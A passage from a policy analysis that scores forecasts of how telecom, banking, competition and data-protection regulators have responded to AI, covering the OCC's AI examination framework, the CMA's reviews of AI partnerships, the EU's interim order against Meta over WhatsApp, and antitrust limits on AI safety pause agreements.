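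Anatel has also adopted an AI governance policy, with principles such as human oversight and with a permanent forum to monitor risks. Digital Watch's *Brazil's telecom regulator adopts AI governance framework* reports that the policy covers the agency's own use of AI. The policy puts no duties on industry, so it should not count as a proposal in a test like this one.

### Scoring the telecom prediction

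The forecast was that telecom regulators would propose consent and disclosure rules for calls or messages that use AI, place the duties on the caller or sender, and keep the existing regulator in charge. Excluding the FCC's ruling, which helped shape that forecast, there are three proposals from two regulators to score.

| Proposal | Instrument | Trigger | Addressee | Institutional form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
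| TRAI's AI authority, 2023 | Miss: binding duties before deployment | Miss: a high-risk use | Miss: companies that build or use AI in any sector | Hit: TRAI, with a new mandate |
| TRAI's spam rules, 2026 | Miss: detection, identity checks and disconnection | Miss: suspected spam, with or without AI | Miss: phone companies | Hit: TRAI |
| Anatel's data-centre rules, 2025 | Miss: approval and audits | Miss: a data centre's role in a telecom network | Miss: data-centre operators | Hit: Anatel |

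The forecast did poorly. It missed all nine of the more informative items, and anyone could have predicted its three hits by assuming that regulators like to keep their work. The spam rules got no credit because their duties fall mainly on phone companies, though a more generous scorer might give partial credit because the rules cover automated calls and can lead to the sender being disconnected.

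Both regulators reused their existing tools. TRAI gave duties to the phone companies it already oversees, and Anatel extended its equipment approval system. But telecom regulators have so many tools that knowing the sector is not enough to predict which one they will choose. A forecaster would probably do better to ignore the sector and ask what a particular regulator does most often, and to whom. This advice is based on results that were already known, so it needs testing on other regulators. Some telecom agencies, such as Germany's network regulator, will be unsuitable for that test because politicians chose their AI work for them.

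### Why computing power is not like spectrum

The regulators also did not propose spectrum-style allocation, the other approach one might have forecast from their work in telecoms. In these documents, neither TRAI nor Anatel proposed quotas, auctions or exclusive rights for computing power or AI models, and the FCC's robocall ruling contains none of these.

Both TRAI and Anatel were also thinking about spectrum at the time. TRAI's AI recommendations repeat a passage from its 2022 advice on auctioning 5G frequencies, but the passage is about a working group to promote uses of 5G. Anatel consulted on its national frequency plan and on data centres in the same months. Neither regulator seems to have thought that the method used for spectrum should also be used for AI.

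Three regulators are a small sample, though. If half of the world's telecom regulators had proposed rationing computing power, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that none of three picked at random had done so. The lack of such proposals among these three makes it unlikely that spectrum-style allocation is telecom regulators' usual response to AI, but others may have proposed it.

There is also a physical reason to expect few such proposals. A radio receiver picks up every signal on its frequency, including the ones it doesn't want. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much information a noisy channel can carry. If the receiver treats other transmissions as noise, the limit for each hertz of bandwidth is:

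bits per second = log₂(1 + S / (N + I))

Here S is the strength of the wanted signal, N is background noise and I is interference from other transmitters. If the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise and there is no interference, the limit is about 10 bits per second. If a second station's signal arrives at equal strength, S and I are both 1,000 times N, and the limit falls to about 1 bit per second. The second station has cut the channel's capacity by about 90 percent without taking anything the first station owned. The first station can't solve the problem by raising its power, because the second can do the same.

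Training a model has no equivalent of radio interference. A company with 10,000 AI chips can do the same number of calculations whether its neighbour has none or a million. The neighbour may push up the price of chips and electricity, but high prices encourage manufacturers to make more chips, whereas the amount of spectrum between 700 and 800 megahertz is fixed.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that scarcity alone could not explain why the American government handed out radio frequencies, because almost everything people use is scarce. Radio had fallen into chaos because nobody had enforceable rights to a frequency. Chips and data centres already have owners, and the law stops others from using them without permission.

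Governments have mostly tried to increase computing power. TRAI wanted at least one AI centre in every Indian state and territory, with computing facilities for training models. India's government has since made more than 38,000 AI chips available at subsidised rates and aims for 100,000, according to PIB. Deciding who gets the subsidised chips is a mild form of allocation, because a company that gets none can still buy its own, whereas a company without a spectrum licence must stay off the frequency. Brazil also tried to increase computing power, through a temporary measure that offered tax incentives for data-centre equipment, as Lefosse reported.

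The comparison with spectrum works better for electricity. A large data centre can use up the spare capacity of a local grid and leave the next applicant waiting years for a connection, but energy regulators and grid companies usually handle that queue. A government could also ration computing power because it feared what someone might train with it. It would then need to judge how dangerous a model could become, and experience with radio interference would be little help.

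## What financial regulators propose for AI

Bank supervisors have been easier to predict than telecom regulators. As forecast, most of their documents tell supervised firms to validate AI models and keep records, and have examiners check the results, although some put much more pressure on firms than others. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure banks' AI operates safely.

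### How model risk management works

Suppose a bank wants a model that estimates how many of its mortgage borrowers will default. The bank enters the model in an inventory, which helps it track the risks of each model and of all its models together. The developers choose a method, test it and document its limits. Then the bank validates the model, ideally using staff who did not build it. According to the OCC, validation includes checking that the model is conceptually sound and comparing its estimates with actual outcomes. The bank monitors the model for as long as it is in use, under policies that assign responsibilities. The same principles apply if the bank buys the model from a vendor.

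Validators also compare the model's predictions with outcomes. Suppose the model predicts that 2 percent of 10,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default within a year, and 320 do. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, and the model would have missed by more than eight standard deviations. But defaults are not independent, because a recession hits many borrowers at once, so the validators would have to find out whether the model was wrong or the year was unusually bad.

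### Why the guidance leaves out generative AI

Chatbots and AI agents are harder to check in this way. A bank can't compare a chatbot's answer to a customer with an outcome a year later, as it can with an estimate. The chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day, and no economic or statistical theory explains its wording. The model's supplier may also update it after the bank has validated it.

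The OCC said it left them out of Bulletin 2026-13, its April guidance on model risk, because they are new and changing rapidly. It also said in the bulletin that it planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of both.

Commentators in American Banker disagreed about the omission. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to resolve many concerns themselves, especially about agents. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argued that the technology was changing too quickly for any fixed framework, and that the regulators had not necessarily stepped back. The OCC's return to the subject in November partly supports the second view. But the agencies were also loosening their approach to models in general. They described the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and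 the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* called continued use of models essential to banks' competitiveness.

The April guidance, which excludes chatbots as too new, has a second gap that has had less attention. Its definition of a model excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance would therefore not cover a very simple program, even if a bank gave it the power to send payments.

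### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, covers both kinds of system. It gives examiners sixteen topics to consider, grouped into six "pillars". The middle column below follows the OCC's descriptions, and the examples come from Morrison Foerster's summary.

| Pillar | What it covers | What a bank may do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the AI system is allowed to take | Document its tasks, the data it can use and who can start it |
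| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is wrong | Assess each use before deployment and after major changes |
| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Require human approval; limit access to data and tools |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Name an owner for each use; report incidents internally |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Test how to suspend the system and carry on without it |
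| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Test the system, check vendors and have auditors review it |

Most of these proposals, including inventories, named owners, vendor checks and internal audits, are ordinary bank supervision that an examiner would have recognised in 2015. Probably only the material on agents would have been unfamiliar. One item there covers AI agents from outside the bank, such as a customer's own assistant logging in to move money between accounts.

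The third column uses "may" because the framework requires nothing in that column. The OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A lending model that approves too many bad loans creates credit risk, a chatbot that misstates a fee creates compliance risk, and an agent that pays the wrong supplier creates operational risk. Banks already have staff and reports for each of these risks, so the instruction avoids a lot of duplicated work. It is also a clear case of carry-over, since the OCC kept its old categories and put AI inside them.

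The drawback is that the framework explicitly does not require anyone to aggregate AI risk. A bank that uses one developer's model for forty tasks could rate every task as low risk and overlook that a single faulty update would affect them all. The framework does mention interdependencies and concentrations, which gives examiners some prompts to look for this problem. Its categories have no obvious place for a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, since that is not a risk to the bank.

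The OCC's term "super intelligence" could mislead readers. In writing on AI safety, superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. The OCC uses the term for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, plus "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of those technologies". It took this definition from an executive order that President Trump signed in September 2026. A fraud filter of the kind banks have used for decades can therefore count as super intelligence. The OCC's document is about payments and customer service. The OCC says it prepared the document with the help of super intelligence and had a human review it.

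### A payment agent and a drafting tool

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. When a bank classifies a use, it may consider factors such as the impact on customers and finances, how easily someone can reverse a mistake, how much the system does by itself and what it has permission to access. A hypothetical numerical example shows why the OCC thinks a simple payment agent could be riskier than a sophisticated drafting tool.

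A bank has a program that follows a fixed rule and pays any supplier invoice that matches an order. It pays 500 invoices a day, averaging $4,000 each, or $2 million in total. After a software change, it starts paying 1 percent of them twice. The bank loses $20,000 a day, or $100,000 if it takes a working week to notice. It can ask the suppliers to return the money, but some will be slow and a few may refuse.

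The same bank uses one of the best available language models to draft internal memos. Perhaps one memo in twenty contains a mistake, but an employee reads each draft before anyone acts on it, and deleting a bad paragraph does no harm. The model is far more capable than the payment program but can do much less damage in this job.

The bank might therefore put the payment program in a higher tier and control it more tightly. It could require what the framework calls a human in the loop, someone who approves each payment before it goes out. At two minutes per invoice, that would take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day and cancel much of the benefit of automation. Alternatively, it could use a human on the loop, who watches the system and can stop it. That person would need a way to suspend the program quickly and an alert for duplicate payments, because an extra $20,000 is hard to notice in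 $2 million of total spending.

These ratings depend on how the bank uses each system. If staff began using the drafting model to write loan refusal letters and sent them with little review, its mistakes would reach customers and could break lending law. The framework suggests reassessing a system after a material change, but a bank may not recognize a gradual shift in how employees use a tool as material.

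### Other countries' guidelines

The OCC's documents helped shape the forecast, so they cannot count as evidence for it. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners who review banks' AI. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. The playbook matches the forecast on all four parts, which does count in the forecast's favour. But the match was fairly easy to predict, because state and federal examiners do similar work and often examine the same banks.

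In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the soundness of banks. In its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), it asks banks to keep an inventory of their models, sort them by risk and have them independently validated. It says AI can make a model more complex and harder to explain, and so calls for closer control. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It would rely on existing, legally binding rules, such as the duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

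Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions went further than the OCC in the range of AI it covers. Its Guideline E-23, published in September 2025 and due to take effect in May 2027, explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods in the definition of a model. It has no exclusion for generative AI like the one the American agencies adopted seven months later. Supervisors in both countries used model risk management, so a forecaster who knew their sector could have predicted the instrument, but not how much AI each would cover.

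The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Under them, financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, judge how much each use matters and apply controls from development to retirement, including for generative AI and agents. The authority's guidelines are not law, but the authority says that how well a firm follows them may affect its assessment of the firm's risk.

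In December 2024, the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, appointed a committee whose report proposed a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI). Some of its 26 recommendations are typical of a bank supervisor, such as board-approved AI policies, inventories, audits and incident reports. More surprisingly, the committee also wanted shared data infrastructure and AI models built in India for the financial sector, and it suggested that supervisors be lenient about a first mistake if the firm had taken proper precautions. The committee's survey had found that only about a fifth of 612 financial firms were using or developing AI, which probably explains why it put so much effort into encouraging adoption.

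The government adapted the seven principles in its AI guidelines for the whole economy from the Indian report. At the time, the telecom regulator's plan for an AI authority was still under review.

South Korea's 2026 guidelines and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) central bank's note from the same year are both for financial firms. South Korea also has a national AI law, which took effect in January 2026 and places binding duties on "high-impact" uses, including loan screening. The UAE note covers consumer protection and responsible use of AI, and the central bank already had binding consumer protection rules.

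| Document | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Does the text bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK principles, 2023 | Banks allowed to calculate capital with their own models | Use of a model, including AI | No, but the supervisor expects banks to follow it |
| Canada's Guideline E-23, 2025 | Federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies | Use of a model, including AI | No, but the supervisor expects firms to follow it |
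| Singapore's proposal, 2025 | Financial institutions | Use of AI | No, but it can affect a firm's risk assessment |
| India's FREE-AI report, 2025 | Firms the central bank regulates, if it adopts the advice | Use of AI | No |
| South Korea's guidelines, 2026 | Financial firms | Use of AI in financial business | No, but a separate law binds some uses |
| UAE note, 2026 | Licensed financial institutions | Use of AI, especially with consumers | No, but separate consumer rules bind |

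The forecast was right about the trigger, the addressee and the institutional form in all six cases. It was also right about the instrument in the UK, Canada and Singapore. It was only partly right about the instrument in India, because it missed the plans for shared infrastructure and Indian models. The Korean and UAE documents are harder to score because they combine controls on AI with broader principles about treating customers properly.

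The forecast did much better for financial regulators than for telecom, but the six cases are not independent. Bank supervisors meet regularly, read each other's guidance and oversee many of the same international banks. The British principles closely resemble the guidance that American supervisors issued in 2011. If supervisors mostly copy each other, the six correct forecasts are weaker evidence of habit within each agency than they seem. A forecaster can still use the pattern, because any such copying takes place within the sector.

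### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

Some financial regulators do not rely on model validation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stockbrokers and investment advisers, and much of its work concerns conflicts of interest. For example, an adviser who earns a commission on one fund has a reason to recommend it even when another would suit the client better.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive analytics. Suppose a trading app earns money whenever its users trade, and its software learns which notifications make them trade more often. The firm would have had to check whether the software put the firm's interests ahead of its investors' and, if so, eliminate or neutralise the effect. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough, as it is for many conflicts under existing rules.

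The proposal covered any method that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, including some spreadsheets. Brokers and advisers objected strongly, and two of the five commissioners voted against it.

The general prediction for financial regulators was that they would propose validation and examination, so a forecaster who used it would have missed the regulatory tool the SEC proposed. Someone who had studied the SEC's own record would probably have mentioned conflicts of interest. As with telecom, the agency's usual work was a better guide to its proposal than its sector was.

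Predicting the SEC's proposal correctly would not have been enough to predict the law, because the SEC never adopted the proposal. Gary Gensler, the chairman who had championed it, left in January 2025 when President Trump returned to office. In June the commission, under new leadership, withdrew it along with thirteen other unfinished proposals and said that any future rule would need a new proposal. The SEC still had the same statutes, and conflicts of interest were still central to its work. A forecaster should therefore predict both what a regulator will propose and whether it will finish the rule before its leadership changes. If the first prediction has an 80 percent chance of being right and the proposal has a 50 percent chance of surviving, the chance of correctly predicting a final rule is 40 percent.

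### Whether guidance can compel

Almost none of the documents above is legally binding, but some people argue that a supervisor's guidance can compel firms anyway. Schwab and colleagues' point about the supervisory relationship applies especially to banks, which need their supervisor's approval for actions such as mergers and could put that approval at risk by ignoring even a suggestion.

American experience used to strongly support the idea that banks will follow guidance even when it isn't law. The 2011 guidance on model risk was not a statute, but banks hired validators and built inventories of their models because of it. American Banker describes it as part of the framework that every major bank used.

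The agencies have since removed much of that pressure. OCC examiners can still cite guidance as an example of sound practice, but cannot criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The OCC and its partner agencies warned in April that they could still act if poor model management led to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. But in August, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation narrowed the meaning of that phrase to focus on material financial risks, as Arnold & Porter's *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, and Enforcement Framework* (2026) explains.

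The same rule limits "matters requiring attention", which are examiners' formal demands that banks fix problems. For a lesser weakness, an examiner can make only an informal "supervisory observation". The bank does not have to act on it, and the examiner cannot formally track whether it does.

In the example of the invented payment program, suppose an examiner finds that the bank never wrote down the program's limits and has no alert for duplicate payments. If the error ran for a month of 21 working days, the bank would lose $420,000. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, that is less than a thousandth of one percent. The examiner could probably issue only an observation unless the problem also broke a law. The outcome could differ at a large, complex bank. Arnold & Porter note that the agencies will set a lower threshold where the risks are greater and may look at harm to a single business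 line.

Guidance probably still compels firms in Singapore, where the supervisor says it considers whether a firm follows its guidance when judging that firm. The claim that guidance compels firms has become much weaker in the United States. A forecaster can learn little about this difference from the label "guidance" and needs to know what an examiner can do to a firm that ignores the text.

Critics also argue that guidance applies only to supervised firms, and this seems the more serious objection for frontier risk. In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, the Consumer Bankers Association asks what happens when a critical AI provider changes its model, suffers a cyber incident or becomes hard to replace. A supervisor can warn banks that a frontier model may help attackers, but the guidance doesn't give the supervisor authority to make the developer fix the model.

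Rules for banks can put some pressure on AI developers through contracts. A bank that has to understand a vendor's model will ask the vendor for test results, and a developer that wants banks as customers has a reason to supply them. But a small bank has little leverage. Even a large bank would ask mostly about reliability, security and customer data, and has no particular reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

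A few statutes apply to suppliers directly. American bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and British law lets the Treasury designate critical suppliers to the financial sector, which the financial regulators can then oversee. An AI developer could conceivably come under either law. But the British regime addresses the risk that a supplier's failure could disrupt the financial system, and people can misuse even a reliable model to cause harm.

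## What competition authorities propose for AI

Competition authorities can deal with AI developers directly, which bank supervisors rarely can. The forecast was that they would treat AI as a question of market power and respond with market studies and merger review. It left out two of their other usual tools, conduct cases and access remedies. In a conduct case, an authority accuses a firm of abusing its position, and an access remedy makes a firm open something it controls to its rivals. The European Commission used both in 2004, when it ordered Microsoft to give competitors the information they needed to make their server software work with Windows.

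With those two tools added, the forecast would fit nearly everything the authorities have done about AI, but only the original version counts.

### How Britain mapped the market

In May 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began a review of foundation models. Its first report, published that September, proposed principles to protect competition and consumers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The CMA's plans to mitigate a "winner takes all dynamic"* (2024). In *AI Foundation Models* (2024), an update published that April, the CMA warned that the sector was developing in ways that risked bad outcomes.

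The update covers the supply chain from chips, data and skilled staff, through the models, to the products people use. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple were active at more than one stage. Together with Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, they were involved in more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments.

The CMA based that number on public information and included deals with no equity stake, as Cooley's *UK Antitrust Enforcer Outlines Growing Concerns for AI Foundation Model Markets* (2024) explains. A multibillion-dollar investment and an agreement to offer a developer's models through a cloud service could each count as one deal. The figure is good evidence that six firms have ties throughout the industry, but not that they control 90 other companies.

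The CMA saw three risks. Firms that control chips or data might withhold them from rivals. Firms with popular products might steer customers towards their own AI, as Microsoft could by building its Copilot assistant into Office and Windows. And partnerships might extend large firms' existing power. In response, the CMA set out non-binding principles, such as access, diversity and fair dealing, and urged companies to follow them.

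### How a partnership can escape merger review

The CMA acknowledged that merger rules do not cover every partnership, and that firms may have designed some deals to avoid them. A deal falls under British merger rules only if one business gains at least "material influence" over another and the deal is large enough in the UK, measured by the target's turnover or by the two firms' share of a market. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* describes five partnerships that the CMA has reviewed since December 2023.

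| Partnership | Did merger rules apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No | Microsoft had a lot of influence but had not gained control of OpenAI's commercial policy |
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | No | No material influence |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | No | No material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | No | Too little UK turnover and too small a market share |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | Yes | Microsoft took on Inflection's staff, know-how and intellectual property |

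Microsoft clearly had influence over OpenAI already, so the CMA considered whether that influence had become control, which would have counted as a new merger. It took 15 months to decide that it had not.

The Amazon deal did not meet the size tests. At the time, the target needed more than £70 million in UK turnover, or the two firms needed a combined 25 percent share of some UK market to which both contributed. Suppose a developer has UK sales of £30 million and 5 percent of the market for AI models, and its investor has another 5 percent. The deal fails both tests even if the investor pays £3 billion, because neither test depends on the price.

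Parliament has since added a "hybrid test", based mainly on the size of one party. It can apply when one firm has a third of a UK market and more than £350 million in UK turnover, as long as the other has some connection to the UK. Bird & Bird think it might have caught the Amazon deal. It would not have changed the outcome for Mistral or for Alphabet's stake in Anthropic, because a deal must still first meet the requirement of material influence.

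The forecast of merger review was therefore correct, but the reviews did not change any of the five deals. The CMA cleared the Inflection deal without conditions because Inflection already had strong competitors.

### Reports from five other countries

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Alphabet with Anthropic. The FTC said the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. A year later, its staff reported that the deals gave the cloud companies some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity over the AI developers. They also warned that the deals could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of computing power and talent.

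Those orders were legally binding, but they only required the companies to answer questions. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, backed only part of the staff report in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025).

Authorities in France, South Korea, Japan and India have also published studies of AI and competition.

| Authority | Main concerns | What it recommended or planned |
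|---|---|---|
| France, June 2024 | Dependence on Nvidia's software; large firms' minority stakes in developers | Consider EU "gatekeeper" rules for cloud services that offer AI models; open public supercomputers to private developers for a fee |
| South Korea, December 2024 | Tying, exclusive deals and the hiring of whole teams | Consider changes to merger review; study how firms acquire data |
| United States, January 2025 | Lock-in; access to computing power, talent and sensitive information | Findings only |
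| Japan, June 2025 | Blocked access to inputs; firms favouring their own products; partnerships used to obtain staff | Keep monitoring the market and update the report |
| India, October 2025 | Collusion through pricing algorithms; barriers to entry | Companies should audit their own AI systems for competition problems |

None of these reports changed companies' legal duties. France's went furthest, recommending that governments create an alternative supply of computing power. India's differs most from the others because its proposed audits would apply to any firm whose software sets prices, which could include a hotel chain as well as a cloud company.

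The forecast was mostly right about these five reports and the CMA's update. All six authorities used market studies or something similar, and all planned to keep the work themselves. The forecast correctly predicted a market-power trigger for every country except India, where it was only partly right. It was less accurate about whom the proposals would address, since much of France's advice was for governments and India's was for companies in general.

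This result should be discounted somewhat, because almost any agency can respond to a new technology by publishing a study. The subject of a study is better evidence than the choice to publish one. The authorities also talk to each other, and in July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission and the two American antitrust agencies issued a joint statement listing many of the same concerns.

### The European Union's order to Meta

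The clearest example of a binding order comes from the EU. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that banned rival general-purpose AI assistants from the interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, which left Meta AI as the only such assistant on the service. The European Commission opened an investigation in December, and Italy's competition authority imposed its own temporary measures the same month. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission considered as bad as the ban.

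On 9 June the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access to WhatsApp (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Interim measures are temporary orders that an authority can issue before it has proved its case. The Commission had to show only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover.

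Meta objected that some of the world's largest companies, including OpenAI, would now use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August. In October the Commission published its full decision, which rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified keeping rivals out (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The order can last until June 2029. The main investigation, which has no deadline, was still open when the Commission issued the order.

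The original forecast correctly predicted the trigger, the addressee and the institutional form, but it missed the instrument used here because it listed only studies and merger review. A forecaster who had reviewed the Commission's past cases would have expected an access remedy, but probably not an interim one, because the Commission had used interim measures only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

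### What these authorities seldom ask

Suppose ten companies sell equally good AI models at low prices, and each model could help someone make a pathogen. A competition authority would see a healthy market. These studies and cases rarely address whether a model would still be dangerous in a competitive market.

The CMA said in its 2024 update that safety is not directly within its remit. It is more concerned about a partnership when the models are "highly capable, with significant future potential", because such models can bring market power. An authority worried about frontier risk would see the same capabilities as a reason to test the models.

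The FTC and the CMA also protect consumers, so they can address slightly more AI issues than competition law alone would allow. The FTC's 2026 statement on AI accuracy is part of its consumer protection work, and the CMA's reply to a 2024 government request covers both competition and consumer protection. But consumer law mostly protects a product's buyers, and most victims of a pathogen made with an AI model's help would never have bought the model.

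The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) argued that healthy competition gives companies a reason to improve safety, accuracy and reliability. This is convincing for faults that customers notice, such as invented court cases, which will drive law firms to a better chatbot. The argument is much less convincing for help with weapons, because ordinary customers will not notice whether a model refuses to give it, and the few who want it will prefer a model that doesn't refuse.

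### Whether more competition makes frontier AI safer

Concentration also creates safety risks. The CMA warned that relying on a handful of firms would make the economy less resilient, because finance, healthcare and defence may all use the same models. Concentration could also weaken outside scrutiny. If there were only one frontier developer, researchers would depend on it for access, and governments would have no rival's models or safety tests to compare with that developer's.

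But rivalry can also harm safety. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that pressure to release more capable models leaves less time to build safeguards and evaluate risks. Wider access can also spread dangerous capabilities. The CMA wants the market to sustain a range of models, including open-source ones, though it recognises risks in both open and proprietary models. Once people download an open-weight model, they can cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer can't monitor how they use it.

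A simple invented example shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance per year of a serious outage, independent of the others. If one developer serves everyone, there is a 2 percent chance that all customers lose service together. With ten developers of equal size, the chance of at least one outage is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

With ten developers instead of one, each outage affects only a tenth of customers. On average, 2 percent of customers are affected in both cases, but ten developers are clearly safer when it comes to outages because a total failure becomes almost impossible.

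Now suppose the 2 percent is each developer's chance of releasing a model that gives real help with a pathogen. One release may be enough for a disaster, so going from one developer to ten raises the total risk from 2 percent to 18 percent. To keep the total at 2 percent, each of the ten would have to cut its chance to about 0.2 percent. If competition rushed them and raised each developer's chance to 3 percent, the total risk would be 26 percent.

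Authorities rarely choose between one developer and ten. In this example, going from five developers to six would raise the risk from 9.6 to 11.4 percent. The added risk also depends on the remedy. The order to Meta gives existing assistants another route to customers and probably adds little frontier risk. An order that gave new developers cheap computing power could add more, unless it came with safety conditions, which a competition authority is poorly placed to write.

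### Whether antitrust law blocks safety agreements

If competition pushes developers to move too fast, they could agree to slow down together. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why such an agreement might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal without considering the justification, and a deal to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

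Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They start again once the danger has been dealt with. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
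- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court could condemn it automatically.

The commitments and checks that would make a pause work would also be the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

A safety justification may not work as an antitrust defense. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more generous about catastrophic AI risks, but a company that relied on this would be taking a legal risk.

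Sharing information about dangers is legally safer than a pause, but companies are cautious about that too. Just Security gives the example of distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. The article recommends a bill that its writers helped develop. Companies may also find the law a convenient excuse for not helping their rivals. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also argued that labs could work together if they had proper antitrust procedures.

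Antitrust law is probably a serious obstacle to a binding pause and a smaller one to sharing warnings. Rivalry between labs would be an obstacle even without the law. No lab paused in response to the 2023 open letter, and Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow.

American authorities have been unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. In September 2026, a week after Anthropic's chief executive called for permission to coordinate a slowdown, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and antitrust exemptions. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The following month, the administration described the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls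 AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also opposes an exemption and calls the request a ruse.

Suspicion of an AI slowdown is reasonable, since it could protect the leading companies from newcomers, but that doesn't settle which safety agreements are legal. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and asked for public comments on replacing them in early 2026. Several groups asked for a section on AI safety, but as of August the agencies had issued no guidance on it. They were more helpful in 2014, when they said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks.

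Even favorable guidance from competition authorities would not stop private lawsuits. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Successful plaintiffs in such cases can receive three times their losses, so if 10 million subscribers had each overpaid by $1 a month for a year and won, the companies would owe $360 million.

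Legislators could offer firmer protection from antitrust law. The Supreme Court exempts private agreements from federal antitrust law if a state clearly authorises and actively supervises them. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that states could use this exemption for AI. A law that required developers to pause at a certain level of danger would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

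A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to address listed risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human oversight. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for that purpose, and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. A court could still stop a delay that was likely to make the risks worse. Antitrust lawyers would then have to argue about how dangerous a model is, which their agencies have so far avoided.

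## What data protection authorities propose for AI

Data protection authorities can also deal with AI developers directly, because developers train their models on text that contains a lot of personal data. The authorities have mostly accepted training without people's consent if the developer meets other conditions.

The original forecast was that authorities would require some lawful basis for using personal data, which need not be consent, and would enforce this with orders and fines. It was much more accurate than the narrower forecast that they would require consent.

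### Consent and the alternatives

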